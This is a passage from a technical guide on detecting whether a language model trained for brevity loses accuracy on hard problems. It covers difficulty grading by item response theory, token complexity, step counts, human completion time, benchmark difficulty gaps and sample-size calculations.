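- difficulty of B = 0 − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.41

Problem A is much harder. The stronger models would get B right 83% of the time, while the weaker ones would get A right only 17% of the time.

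In practice the abilities are unknown too, so software searches for the abilities and difficulties that together make the observed results most probable. But if the strong and weak models were tested on entirely different problems, and no other models link the two sets, the data can't distinguish strong models from easy problems.

When every model has attempted every problem equally often, the one-parameter model ranks the problems in the same order as their raw failure rates. Fitting sets each problem's difficulty so that the expected number of correct answers, the sum of σ(ability − difficulty) over all attempts, equals the observed number. Two problems with the same number of correct answers therefore get the same difficulty, whichever models answered them correctly.

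When a one-parameter item response model is fitted to complete data, its difficulty ranking depends on how many models failed each problem, not on how capable those models are. Sun and colleagues, who estimated the difficulty of problems in 25 benchmarks, nevertheless argue for item response theory on the grounds that difficulty should depend on the failing models' capability. Li and colleagues report estimated difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778 for two problems that were each solved by 13 of their 35 models. They attribute the gap to the greater ability of the models that solved the first problem, but a one-parameter fit to the 35 models' results could not produce it. The gap more likely arose because the researchers added the answers of 400 simulated models before fitting, and these could differ between the two problems. Over all 2,000 problems, the fitted difficulty and the plain error rate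 had almost the same correlation with the human ratings, 0.342 and 0.336.

An evaluator who has every reference model's result on every problem can sort the problems by failure rate without fitting an item response theory model. Fitting one is worth the effort when some results are missing or when the evaluator plans to add problems later. To grade a new problem, the evaluator runs the reference models on it and estimates only its difficulty, keeping the models' ability estimates fixed.

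A two-parameter model also estimates how sharply each problem separates strong models from weak ones, so it matters which models succeeded. Sun and colleagues compared this model with the simpler one on 25 benchmarks. The simpler model scored better on 21 of them, using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and the two-parameter estimates were unreliable on the other four. For multiple-choice questions, the model must also allow for guessing. The probability of success becomes g + (1 − g)σ(ability − difficulty), where g is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, this raises the 5% in the table to 29%.

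Running the reference models takes most of the compute. For most benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used 12 models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, drawn from all parts of a public leaderboard. With eight answers per problem from each model, MATH-500 alone required 48,000 answers. Twelve models seem to be enough, because when they left out any one model and refitted, the difficulties correlated at 0.91 or better with the originals on every benchmark they checked this way. The variety of models may matter as much as the number. When Li and colleagues fitted difficulties using only their 11 Qwen models, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.34 to 0.28. They attribute the drop to the small number of models, but models from one family are also likely to share weaknesses.

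### The old model's own pass rate

None of these grades identifies the problems that the old model is in danger of losing. To find them, the evaluator can sample several answers to each problem from the old model and group the problems by pass rate. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, with an average of 4.8 attempts per task, the agent always solved 49.8% of tasks, sometimes solved 17.7% and never solved 32.5%. The tasks that the old model solves only sometimes are most at risk of a loss, while those it never solves can't show one.

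A difficulty grade assigned independently of the old model mixes problems that model never solves with problems it sometimes solves. Suppose the hard stratum has 100 problems, including 60 that neither the old model nor the new one ever solves. If accuracy on the other 40 falls from 50% with the old model to 30% with the new one, accuracy on the whole stratum falls only from 20% to 12%. Grouping problems by the old model's pass rate would separate out those 40 and show the full 20-point loss.

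However, a measured pass rate depends partly on luck. A problem with a true pass rate of 50% will yield at most one correct answer in four samples 31% of the time, and the evaluator will then grade it as hard. If the evaluator compares the new model with those same four answers, the problem's pass rate will probably seem to improve even if its true pass rate is unchanged. This effect, called *regression to the mean*, hides real losses on the hard stratum and creates false ones on the easy stratum, by an amount that depends mainly on the number of samples. The evaluator can remove the bias by grading problems with one batch of the old model's answers and comparing the new model with a second batch, but this requires more sampling.

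Grading problems by the new model's own results can show a loss that isn't real. If the old and new models each have a 50% chance of solving every problem, and a problem counts as hard when the new model's single answer to it was wrong, then the new model scores 0% on the hard problems and the old one scores about 50%. This looks like a 50-point loss, although the models are equally good. The grading is circular because the results under test also determine which problems count as hard. A milder form of circular grading occurs when the old or new model is one of the reference models used to grade difficulty, so the evaluator should leave both out.

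An independent difficulty grade is safer for the main comparison, preferably one from reference models about as strong as the old model. Grading by the old model's pass rate on a separate batch makes a good second analysis. If only the second analysis shows a loss, the problems the old model could barely solve are probably scattered across the independent grade's strata. The loss is still real if a test shows it is larger than noise would explain.

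### Checking the grade and drawing the strata

If difficulty grades are useful, accuracy should fall steadily from the easiest stratum to the hardest, even for models that weren't used to grade the problems. This pattern is largely guaranteed for the reference models used for grading. An evaluator with several reference models can test the grades by leaving one model out, regrading the problems with the rest, and measuring the omitted model's accuracy in each stratum.

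Gao and colleagues' results show why it matters which models the evaluator uses for the check. They divided their ratings into four tiers and tested 15 models, including these:

| Model | Rating 1–3 | Rating 3–5 | Rating 5–7 | Rating 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 53.1% | 10.9% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.4% | 25.0% | 21.8% | 15.8% |
| o1-mini | 82.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% | 42.7% |

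For o1-mini, the strongest of the 15 models, accuracy falls from each tier to the next. GPT-4o's accuracy drops by 43 points from the first tier to the second, but by only 3 from the second to the third. Mathstral and three other weak models score higher on the third tier than on the second. The ratings would therefore work for comparing two versions of a model like o1-mini, but for a model like Mathstral they do little more than separate the first tier from the rest. Ratings need to be checked on models of about the same ability as the ones under test.

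Average accuracy can fall steadily as difficulty rises even when many problems are graded wrongly. Sun and colleagues therefore also count how often a model does worse on the easier of two problems than on the harder one. The rate ranged from about 6% on a set of logic puzzles to 29% on a set of deduction questions, just under their limit of 30%. At 29%, the evaluator should trust differences between broad strata but not the grades of single problems.

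The mix of subjects in each stratum also needs checking. In Gao and colleagues' tests, o1-mini solved 68% of the algebra problems and 38% of the discrete mathematics problems. If the hard stratum consists mainly of discrete mathematics, a loss there may reflect the subject rather than the difficulty. Comparing strata within each subject separates the effects of subject and difficulty, if there are enough problems.

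Researchers have not agreed on how many strata to use. MATH has five levels, Gao and colleagues used four tiers, and Al-Haque and Johnson suggest reporting results by quartile of difficulty. Using more strata makes the result for each one noisier. With 500 problems, one answer to each and an accuracy near 50%, a stratum's standard error is about 4 percentage points with three strata and 7 with ten. Three to five strata is a sensible range for a few hundred problems. A set of 30 problems is too small for most purposes. Sun and colleagues found that the five widest gaps between neighbouring problems in AIME 2024 cover half of its difficulty range. Repeated sampling cannot detect a loss confined to one of these gaps.

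Researchers should fix the boundaries before testing the new model because small shifts can change the result. Suppose the new model solves four fewer of the 40 hardest problems, a 10-point loss. If three of those four are among the six easiest of the 40, moving the boundary to exclude those six reduces the loss to one problem in 34, or about 3 points. Someone who has seen the results can choose a boundary that supports their preferred conclusion, perhaps without meaning to. Hand-drawn tiers like those of Sun, Zhou and colleagues are fine for exploring data, but a later test should use new results.

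### Wrong answer keys and ambiguous problems

A problem with a wrong answer key looks very hard, because models that solve it correctly get no credit. Even a low error rate can therefore contaminate the hard stratum. Gao and colleagues collected answers from a web forum, had annotators check them, and removed inconsistent cases. They then found that 97.3% of a sample of 150 were right. At an error rate of 2.7%, a set of 1,000 problems has 27 wrong keys. If difficulty is graded by model failures, nearly all 27 of those problems will end up among the hardest 100 and make up over a quarter of that stratum.

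Both models will score close to zero on problems with wrong answer keys, which makes a real loss look smaller. If 27 of a stratum's 100 problems have wrong keys and accuracy on the other 73 falls from 40% to 28%, the stratum score falls from 29.2% to 20.4%, so a 12-point loss looks like an 8.8-point loss. A wrong key can also produce a false loss if the old model makes the same mistake as the key and the new model doesn't. Source labels don't concentrate wrong keys in this way, although difficult problems may still have more of them because fewer people can check the answers.

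To find wrong answer keys, the evaluator can look for problems where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, and have a person solve them. An evaluator who removes a faulty problem should remove it for both models, and for a reason that doesn't depend on which model benefits.

Faulty checking can also make hard tasks look easy. Al-Haque and Johnson cite two audits of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software issues. The audits found that many apparent successes came from leaked solutions or from tests too weak to reject a wrong fix. Filtering these out cut the success rates by more than half.

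Ambiguous problems are spread more widely across difficulty levels. If the answer key assumes a reading that models rarely choose, the problem looks hard. If they choose it about half the time, the problem looks partially solvable, and a change in which reading they prefer can look like a loss or gain in ability. Al-Haque and Johnson's results give some support to this second pattern. Features of the description's wording, many of them signs of possible ambiguity, were among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of tasks of middling predicted difficulty, but for only 7% of the hardest. Part of that contrast comes from grouping tasks by predicted difficulty, since a task gets a middling prediction when no strong feature of the fix or repository pushes the prediction up or down.

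### Memorised problems

A model may answer a problem correctly because it saw the problem and its answer in training, which makes the problem look easy when difficulty is graded by pass rate. Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, tested this with number sequences from a public online encyclopedia. He graded each sequence by computing whether a simple recurrence generates it, so memorisation couldn't affect the grade. He then showed three models the first 20 terms of each sequence and asked them for the next three terms and whether they recognised the sequence.

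Among the easy sequences, Llama 3.3 70B correctly continued 5 of the 6 it reported recognising and none of the other 14. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 8 of 10 recognised sequences right and 4 of 7 unrecognised ones. Recognition made little difference for GPT-4o, which got 4 of 11 recognised sequences right and 4 of 9 unrecognised ones. The samples are small, the models' reports of recognition may be wrong, and famous sequences may also be simpler, but Llama's results are still hard to explain without memorisation.

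Ganeshan predicted before the test that models would be confidently wrong on the sequences with no recurrence. But confident errors were more common on the easy stratum for all three models. He had computed the strata from the sequences alone, so the test could show that his prediction was wrong.

Memorisation can hide a loss on hard problems. If the old model has memorised a hard problem, its pass rate puts the problem in the easy stratum, and the new model may still recall the answer even if it can no longer work it out. Retraining can also weaken recall, which then looks like a loss on easy problems. Using problems written after both models' training data ends avoids this. For older problems, the evaluator can test reworded versions. Li and colleagues found that superficial rewriting lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 68.6% on easy problems and from 62.5% to 43.8% on hard ones. Such a drop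 can come from memorised answers or from general sensitivity to wording, so it is a reason to inspect the problems more closely, not proof of memorisation.

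## Grading problems by the reasoning they require

The grades described so far sort problems by how often people or models fail them, or by features that predict failure. For a model trained for brevity, an evaluator also needs to grade problems by how much reasoning they require, because such a model is likely to fail first on problems whose solutions take many steps, whether or not they are rated hard.

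A problem that requires a lot of reasoning can have a low failure rate, and one that requires little can have a high failure rate. Following a ball through 60 swaps between five boxes is easy for a patient person, but it takes about 60 steps. Nearly every model may fail a question about an obscure theorem, yet a model that knows the theorem can answer in a sentence. A model that has learned in training to stop early may start to fail the ball problem but still answer the theorem question. An evaluator who grades by failure rate may well put the ball problem in the easy stratum, where gains on other easy problems can hide the loss.

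### Token complexity

*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) measures how much reasoning individual questions need. Five models from 2024 answered 500 questions from each of three mathematics sets, with 31 different prompts for each question. Some prompts asked for brevity or set a limit on words, tokens or steps, while others asked for bad grammar, Chinese or only numbers.

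For most questions, answers above a certain length were correct and shorter ones were wrong, whatever their style. On one MATH-500 problem the dividing line for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and only 2 of the 31 answers fell on the wrong side of it. The researchers call this threshold the question's *token complexity* for that model, and estimate it as follows:

1. Record the length of each of the 31 answers and whether it is correct.
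2. Take each observed length in turn as a possible threshold, and predict that answers at least that long are correct and shorter ones wrong.
3. Keep the threshold that makes the most correct predictions.
4. If predicting that every answer is wrong works better than any threshold, set the token complexity to infinity. This happens when the model never solves the question.

Suppose a model's answers are wrong at 20, 45 and 90 tokens and right at 60, 75, 150 and 300. A threshold of 60 tokens misclassifies only the 90-token answer. Every other threshold makes at least two mistakes, so the estimate is 60.

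The best thresholds classified between 90% and 97% of answers correctly, depending on the model and the question set. Part of this success is automatic, because the best threshold classifies every answer correctly on a question that the model always or never solves, however length and accuracy are related. On one of the sets, GPT-4o solved 42% of questions with no working and missed 19% when told to think step by step. If the thresholds were perfect on all of those questions, they classified only about 80% of answers correctly on the remaining 39%, compared with 92% overall. The threshold therefore seems real, but less sharp than one would think from the overall figure.

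Token complexity also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku had accuracies of 97% and 95% on GSM8K, but their mean token complexities were 18 and 42. The measurements cover only mathematics and models that write fairly short answers, so the thresholds may be less clear for programming or for models that reason over tens of thousands of tokens.

Lee, Che and Peng also work out how to get the most correct answers from a limited number of tokens. If each problem has a threshold and all problems count equally, a model does best by solving the problems with the lowest thresholds first and giving up on the rest when the tokens run out. For example, if eight problems need 500 tokens each and two need 8,000 each, solving all ten takes 20,000 tokens. A model that skips the two long problems uses only 4,000 tokens, 80% fewer, and still scores 80%. A length penalty in training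 can have the same effect.

### Counting steps

For some tasks, an evaluator can count the necessary steps without running a model. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, used ten tasks that a finite automaton can represent. A finite automaton is an imaginary machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state each time it reads a symbol. To decide whether 00110 contains an even or odd number of ones, the machine needs two states (even and odd) and takes five steps, one per digit.

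Both numbers make a task more complex, and the researchers varied them separately:

| Task | More states come from | More steps come from |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | More objects | More swaps |
| Finding a position on a grid | A larger grid or more dimensions | More turns |
| Working out what a program does | A larger program | A longer run of the program |
| Evaluating a nested logical expression | More kinds of operator | Deeper nesting |

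For each combination of states and steps, they grouped a model's answers by length and found the length at which accuracy peaked. Across 11 models, this best length had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the number of steps, and every model's correlation was at least 0.60. The average correlation with the number of states was only 0.23, or 0.34 without one 7-billion-parameter model whose correlation was −0.88.

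A model may also succeed with an answer shorter than the best length, so the best length is not quite the required length. The researchers let answer length vary naturally and, where they could, sampled without randomness, so long and short answers mostly came from different problems, which may have differed in other ways. Still, it makes sense that steps matter more than states, because a model that writes out its working has to write something for each step.

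To test brevity training, an evaluator can generate shuffling problems with five objects and 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 swaps, and compute the answers with a program. If the model trained for brevity matches the old one up to 20 swaps and falls behind at 40, neither missing knowledge nor a wrong answer key can explain the gap. Such tasks are artificial, so a loss on them is a reason to look for one in real work but doesn't prove that it exists there.

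### Why the requirement grows with problem size

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove that for some problems the number of reasoning tokens must grow with the size of the input. They use the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), a simplified description of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Wherever the text the model has read and written so far is split in two, the only information from the first part that it can use to produce its next token is a summary of *a* bits, made without knowing the second part, and *b* individual tokens that it looks up. Both *a* and *b* stay fixed however long the input is.

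A summary of *a* bits can take only 2^a values, so among more than 2^a different beginnings of a text, at least two must have the same summary. If the model also looks up the same tokens in both, it can't tell them apart, even when the same ending would make the correct answer "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Writing reasoning tokens lets the model look up more of the input, but the researchers construct pairs of inputs that still look identical to the model at every step unless the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the input's length.

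They prove this for three problems:

- deciding whether a string of n zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros;
- deciding whether any two numbers in a list sum to zero with the last one, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock;
- deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path from one point to another.

In the tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 500 instances of each problem at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as size increased. At every reasoning setting from low to high, it was almost always right, and its token use rose roughly linearly with size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the first two problems at size 101, and its accuracy on the counting problem still dropped to about 75%.

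They then switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer within a fixed number of words. The counting problem gave no useful result, because the model often refused to count step by step or jumped to a wrong total. On the list and path problems, limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and the model did worse as the input grew. With a limit of 200 words, accuracy was near perfect even at size 101. A limit that is harmless on small inputs can therefore reduce accuracy on larger ones. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that any method that sets a reasoning budget regardless of input size must eventually fail on such problems, and they recommend testing models with shortened reasoning on several sizes of each problem.

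A problem's size alone doesn't reliably show how much reasoning it requires. Finding the largest number in a list or checking whether two strings are equal needed almost no reasoning at any size tested. The researchers also show that when a model follows a chain of pointers through a table, the tokens needed depend on the length of the chain, not the size of the table, which agrees with the finding about steps and states. The proofs give only a rate of growth, so an evaluator can't use them to calculate how many tokens a particular problem needs. They also don't cover a model that can run a program to do the counting.

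### Human completion time

Most practical tasks have no convenient count of steps, but the time a person takes to complete them can roughly measure the work involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this time to compute a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half of the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets out the method. People attempt each task, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives its time t, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits the curve

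P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the S-shaped curve of item response theory, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness with which its success falls as tasks get longer. Here the difficulty of a task comes from people, so the choice of reference models can't affect it.

A comparison of horizons alone can miss a loss on long tasks. Take an old and a new model that both have a horizon of one hour, with β equal to 0.6 for the old model and 1.0 for the new one when log counts doublings:

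| Human time | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 12% |

The new model has lost nearly half of its successes on four-hour tasks, but its horizon has not changed. An evaluator should compare the success rates at each task length, or at least both fitted numbers.

Human time is an imperfect measure of how much reasoning a problem requires. A programmer may spend an hour reading documentation that a model already knows, or waiting for a program to finish. Counting only successful attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter, because slower people give up. Every task from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, is given a fixed rating of eight hours instead of being timed individually.

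Long tasks are also scarce because they are expensive to time. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error on 31 tasks is still about 9 percentage points. METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones.

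### Why a model's own answer length is a poor guide

The length of one model's answers is an unreliable measure of the length a problem requires, though it would take much less work to obtain. Models often write far more than a problem needs, and on the hardest problems they often write less than on slightly easier ones.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In every combination of model and question set, the shortest of the ten answers was correct for more than 60% of questions, so much of the extra length was unnecessary.

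Answer length also did not rise steadily with difficulty. In three of the four combinations, the model wrote shorter answers on average to questions it never solved than to questions it occasionally solved, and length fell again as the questions became easy. On MATH, DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens on questions that neither model ever solved and 6,646 on questions that only DeepScaleR ever solved. Lengths on never-solved questions also varied widely, so the length of an answer to a single question is weak evidence of that question's difficulty.

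Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, found the same rise and fall in reasoning models of several sizes. The models gave clearly shorter answers to problems they failed in all ten attempts than to problems they solved about 20% of the time. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, but a model may also stop early because it lacks the knowledge to try anything else. Some of the failed problems may be easy ones with wrong answer keys, so that short, sensible answers are marked wrong.

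Lee, Che and Peng compared answer lengths with token complexity and found that the rank correlation mostly lay between 0 and 0.6 across their prompts. A model tends to write more when a problem requires more tokens, but the correlation is too weak for answer length to serve as a grade of difficulty.

Sorting by the new model's answer length is worse still, because training for brevity changed that length. For example, a test might have 400 problems that need little reasoning and 100 that need a lot. The old model solves 92% of the first group and 60% of the second. The new model solves 98% of the first group. In the second group, it stops early and fails on 40 problems, 24 of which the old model had solved. On the other 60, it still reasons at length and solves the same 36 as the old model.

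| Grouping | Problems | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little reasoning required | 400 | 92% | 98% |
| Much reasoning required | 100 | 60% | 36% |
| New model's answer is short | 440 | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| New model's answer is long | 60 | 60% | 60% |

Grouping problems by the length of reasoning they require shows a loss of 24 points. Grouping them by the new model's answer length shows no change in either group, because the problems it abandons have short answers and are grouped with the easy ones. Using the old model's answer length avoids this error, but that length still includes wasted tokens and puts the hardest problems in the wrong group.

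### Estimating required length and comparing the models

Asking other models to solve the same problem at several lengths gives a better estimate. In *DART*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) did something similar to make training data. They blended the parameters of a long-reasoning model with those of a version trained on shortened solutions, in 11 proportions. For each problem, they kept a correct answer from the blend that tended to give the shortest answers.

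One correct answer is enough for that purpose but not for grading a test problem, because it may be a guess. On a question with ten options, 20 very short attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one lucky success. The evaluator should therefore look for the shortest length at which answers are *reliably* correct:

1. Choose at least three reference models, leaving out the old model, the new model and any close relatives. They must report how many reasoning tokens they use, which Tomlinson and colleagues found that some providers' models do not.
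2. Run each reference model on each problem at about five length settings, using effort controls or prompts, with eight answers at each setting. Record the actual lengths, because models often ignore the limit they are given.
3. For each model, find the shortest setting at which at least seven of the eight answers are correct. The median length of those correct answers is the model's estimate. If no setting qualifies, record the estimate as infinite.
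4. Take the median of the models' estimates as the problem's grade.
5. Fix the boundaries of the length bins before running the new model. Equal ratios, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, suit lengths better than equal differences.
6. Run the old and new models without any length limit beyond the usual token cap, and plot the accuracy of both against the bins.

Requiring seven correct answers in eight excludes most lucky passes, since a model with a true pass rate of 50% meets that requirement only 3.5% of the time at any one setting. With three models, the procedure needs 120 answers per problem, or 36,000 for a set of 300. The evaluator can reuse the grades for every later comparison on the same problems.

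For one problem, the first reference model might give these results:

| Median length in tokens | 400 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 8 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Its estimate is about 2,500 tokens. The single success at 400 tokens doesn't count. If the other two models give 1,800 and 6,000, the median is 2,500 and the problem goes into the middle bin. Suppose the evaluator grades 300 problems in this way and then runs both models:

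| Required length | Problems | Old model | New model | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 120 | 90% | 95% | +6 |
| 1,001 to 4,000 | 100 | 75% | 79% | +4 |
| Over 4,000 | 50 | 60% | 40% | −10 |
| No finite grade | 30 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| All | 300 | 72% | 72% | 0 |

The average is unchanged, but accuracy on the problems that need the longest reasoning has fallen by 20 points.

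Human difficulty labels might have hidden this loss. Suppose people label 100 of the 300 problems hard, including 25 of the 50 longest, and the new model loses five of those 25 and five of the other 25, which are long but routine and labelled easy. If three of its ten gains on shorter problems are on ones labelled hard, it solves only two fewer hard problems, a drop of 2 points. Among the problems labelled easy, the other seven gains more than offset the five losses.

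Problems that need long reasoning are often difficult in other ways too, so a loss in the longest bin does not by itself prove that the new model stops too early. If there are enough problems, the evaluator can compare those that need long reasoning with those that need little, matching them by how often the reference models fail. A loss confined to the problems that need long reasoning is then stronger evidence that length is the cause.

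### Problems that no reference model solves

Zhang and colleagues leave out any problem that none of their blended models solves. This is sensible for training data, because the model being trained needs a correct answer to imitate. In a test, the same filter would remove problems that a strong old model may solve but its replacement may not.

Putting these problems in the longest bin would also be a mistake. Lee, Che and Peng's infinite token complexity means only that the model did not succeed at the lengths it tried. The problem may need more tokens than any setting allowed, it may need a fact that the models don't know, or its answer key may be wrong. In the example, adding the 30 ungraded problems to the 50 longest would reduce the measured loss in that bin from 20 points to 12.5.

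The evaluator should keep problems that no reference model solved as a separate group, score both models on it and include it in the overall average. After the usual check for wrong answer keys, the evaluator may be able to grade some of the remaining problems by running a stronger reference model or giving the same ones a higher token cap. If the steps can be counted or people have timed the task, the evaluator can use the step count or the time to grade a problem that no model has solved.

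## Choosing the test problems and running both models

Once the problems are graded by difficulty, the evaluator decides which ones to include, how many answers to sample for each, and what settings to use when running the two models. Each decision limits how small a loss on hard problems the comparison can detect. Sampling more answers per problem can't make up for having too few problems, and neither more samples nor more problems will help if a token cap cuts off one model's answers more often than the other's.

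### Matching the intended mix of difficulties

Sun and colleagues place difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and write a benchmark score as an integral:

score = ∫ s(z) dν(z)

Here s(z) is the model's accuracy on problems of difficulty z, and ν is the share of the benchmark's problems at each difficulty. For a finite set of problems, the integral is just the ordinary average. Writing it this way lets an evaluator swap in a different mix, such as the difficulty of the requests that users actually send, and ask how far the comparison of two models would change. Sun and colleagues prove a limit:

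|measured change − intended change| ≤ L × W₁

The measured change is the change in average accuracy on the benchmark, and the intended change is the change in average accuracy under the intended mix of problems. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance that problems would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. L is the maximum rate at which the difference in accuracy between the models changes with difficulty.

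Suppose a new model is 4 points better on the easiest problems and 12 points worse on the hardest, with the change varying linearly in between, so that L is 16 points over the whole scale. If the intended mix is an even spread of difficulty, the average change on that mix is −4 points. MATH-500 is 0.164 away from an even spread, so the measured change can differ from −4 by at most 16 × 0.164 = 2.6 points. The measured average must therefore fall, so the evaluator gets the direction of the change right, even if the size is off.

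The limit is of little use when a loss sets in abruptly. If the new model is 4 points better up to difficulty 0.80 and 12 points worse from 0.85 onwards, L is 16/0.05 = 320 and the limit becomes 52 points, although results on the two mixes could never differ by more than 16 points. A model trained for brevity may well fail this abruptly, and nobody knows L before the test. It is safer to score each stratum separately and weight the strata by their intended shares, because then only the mix inside each stratum can distort the result.

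Sun and colleagues measured how far 25 popular benchmarks are from an even spread of problem difficulty. They chose an even spread as the target because it is the only mix that keeps the full average difference between two models in the worst case, if nobody knows at which difficulties the models differ. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away, including MATH-500, HumanEval and all three MMLU-Pro science sets.

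An evaluator who suspects a loss on hard problems already has an idea of where the models differ, and should include more hard problems than an even spread would. The distance also doesn't indicate which way a set is skewed, so a set with too few hard problems can get the same figure as one with too few easy ones. Because the researchers rescaled each benchmark to put its easiest problem at 0 and its hardest at 1, even a set of grade-school sums could look perfectly even. To find out whether a test is hard enough, the evaluator has to run the reference models on some of the hardest real requests and see whether any test problems are as difficult.

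An evaluator with a large pool of graded problems can choose a subset that fits the intended mix of difficulties. To select n problems, Sun and colleagues divide the intended mix into n equal shares and, for each share, pick the unused problem closest to its middle difficulty. They used this method to select subsets with an even spread of difficulty from eight mathematics benchmarks. The average rank correlation between each benchmark's ordering of models and the ordering from the other seven rose from 0.890 to 0.930. Most of the benefit came from two benchmarks, and the other six improved by 0.03 or less. If both models have already answered the problems, weighting the strata is better than discarding answers.

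### Losses that fall between problems

Suppose the new model scores 40 points lower than the old one on problems of difficulty 0.60 to 0.75 and the same on all others, and the benchmark has no problems in that range. The two models are then equally good on every problem in the benchmark, so sampling a thousand answers per problem instead of eight would not help reveal the loss.

Sun and colleagues prove a theorem about the widest gap in difficulty between neighbouring problems. If a change covers an interval no wider than this gap, then in the worst case no test can detect the change more often than it raises false alarms. If the interval is wider than the gap, at least one problem lies inside it, and the chance of detection approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

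The theorem is stated for improvements, but it also holds for losses. "Before" and "after" are only labels for two accuracy curves. Labelling the new model "before" and the old one "after" turns a loss into an improvement, and the meaning of "no change" stays the same.

The reassuring half of the theorem has two practical limits. First, it can require many answers. With 30 problems and a 5% false-alarm rate, the bounds in the proof give about 320 answers per problem from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point change on a single problem. The bounds are cautious, so fewer might be enough. Second, the theorem assumes that accuracy depends only on difficulty. A drop on one problem may instead come from its subject or wording, so an evaluator needs several problems in every difficulty interval that matters.

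In the survey, eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap covering at least a tenth of their range. The widest, 0.217, was in a set of 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. Even the larger HumanEval set, with 164 problems, had a gap of 0.165, although the gaps would be less than 0.01 if its problems were evenly spaced. The estimates are uncertain by roughly 0.02 to 0.04, so a benchmark near the 0.10 threshold could fall on either side.

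A loss in accuracy on hard problems is unlikely to fall entirely within one gap in the difficulties the set covers. If the loss starts at some difficulty and continues upwards, it will appear on any harder problems in the set. The greater danger is that even the hardest problems in the set are too easy to show the loss, and the rescaled difficulties in the survey can't show whether they are.

### Writing new problems

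The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is BenchFill, a procedure for writing problems of a chosen difficulty. It works as follows:

1. Find the widest gap and take its midpoint as the target.
2. Give a language model existing problems from near the gap, with their difficulties, and ask it to rewrite them at the target difficulty.
3. Have a second model check the answer to each new problem.
4. Grade the problems that pass with the reference models, using item response theory.
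5. Add the best attempts to the examples and repeat, for up to eight rounds of 16 problems each.
6. Have at least three people check the problem closest to the target before adding it.

Adding three problems to each of eight benchmarks cut the combined width of the three widest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed problems would have cut it by 35%, and the same number of rewrites without the search would have cut it by 18%. The researchers also extended three years of AIME from 30 problems to between 50 and 53. These results show that the procedure hits a target difficulty, but they don't show that the extended sets catch losses the originals miss.

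BenchFill fills gaps between existing problems, so an evaluator whose set is too easy must find harder problems elsewhere. Rewrites of one problem are also likely to share its subject and method, so a model that fails one will tend to fail the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, the standard error of a model's score tripled after accounting for this kind of grouping. If changes in score within groups of five rewrites have a correlation of 0.5, 100 such problems measure the average change about as precisely as 33 independent ones.

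### How many problems and how many samples

The precision of a stratum's result depends on both the number of problems, n, and the number of answers sampled from each model per problem, k. Let p_old and p_new be the two models' true pass rates on a problem, and δ = p_new − p_old the true change. The variance of the measured mean change, in a form equivalent to Miller's, is

[Var(δ) + E(p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new))/k] / n

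The first term, Var(δ), measures how much the true change varies between problems, so another set of problems from the same source would have given a somewhat different mean. The second term is the noise from sampling answers. A single answer from a model with pass rate p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging k answers divides this by k. E denotes the mean over problems. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error.

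Take Var(δ) = 0.04, which means that true changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 0.4 for the expectation in the second term. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Problems in the stratum | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 32 | Unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

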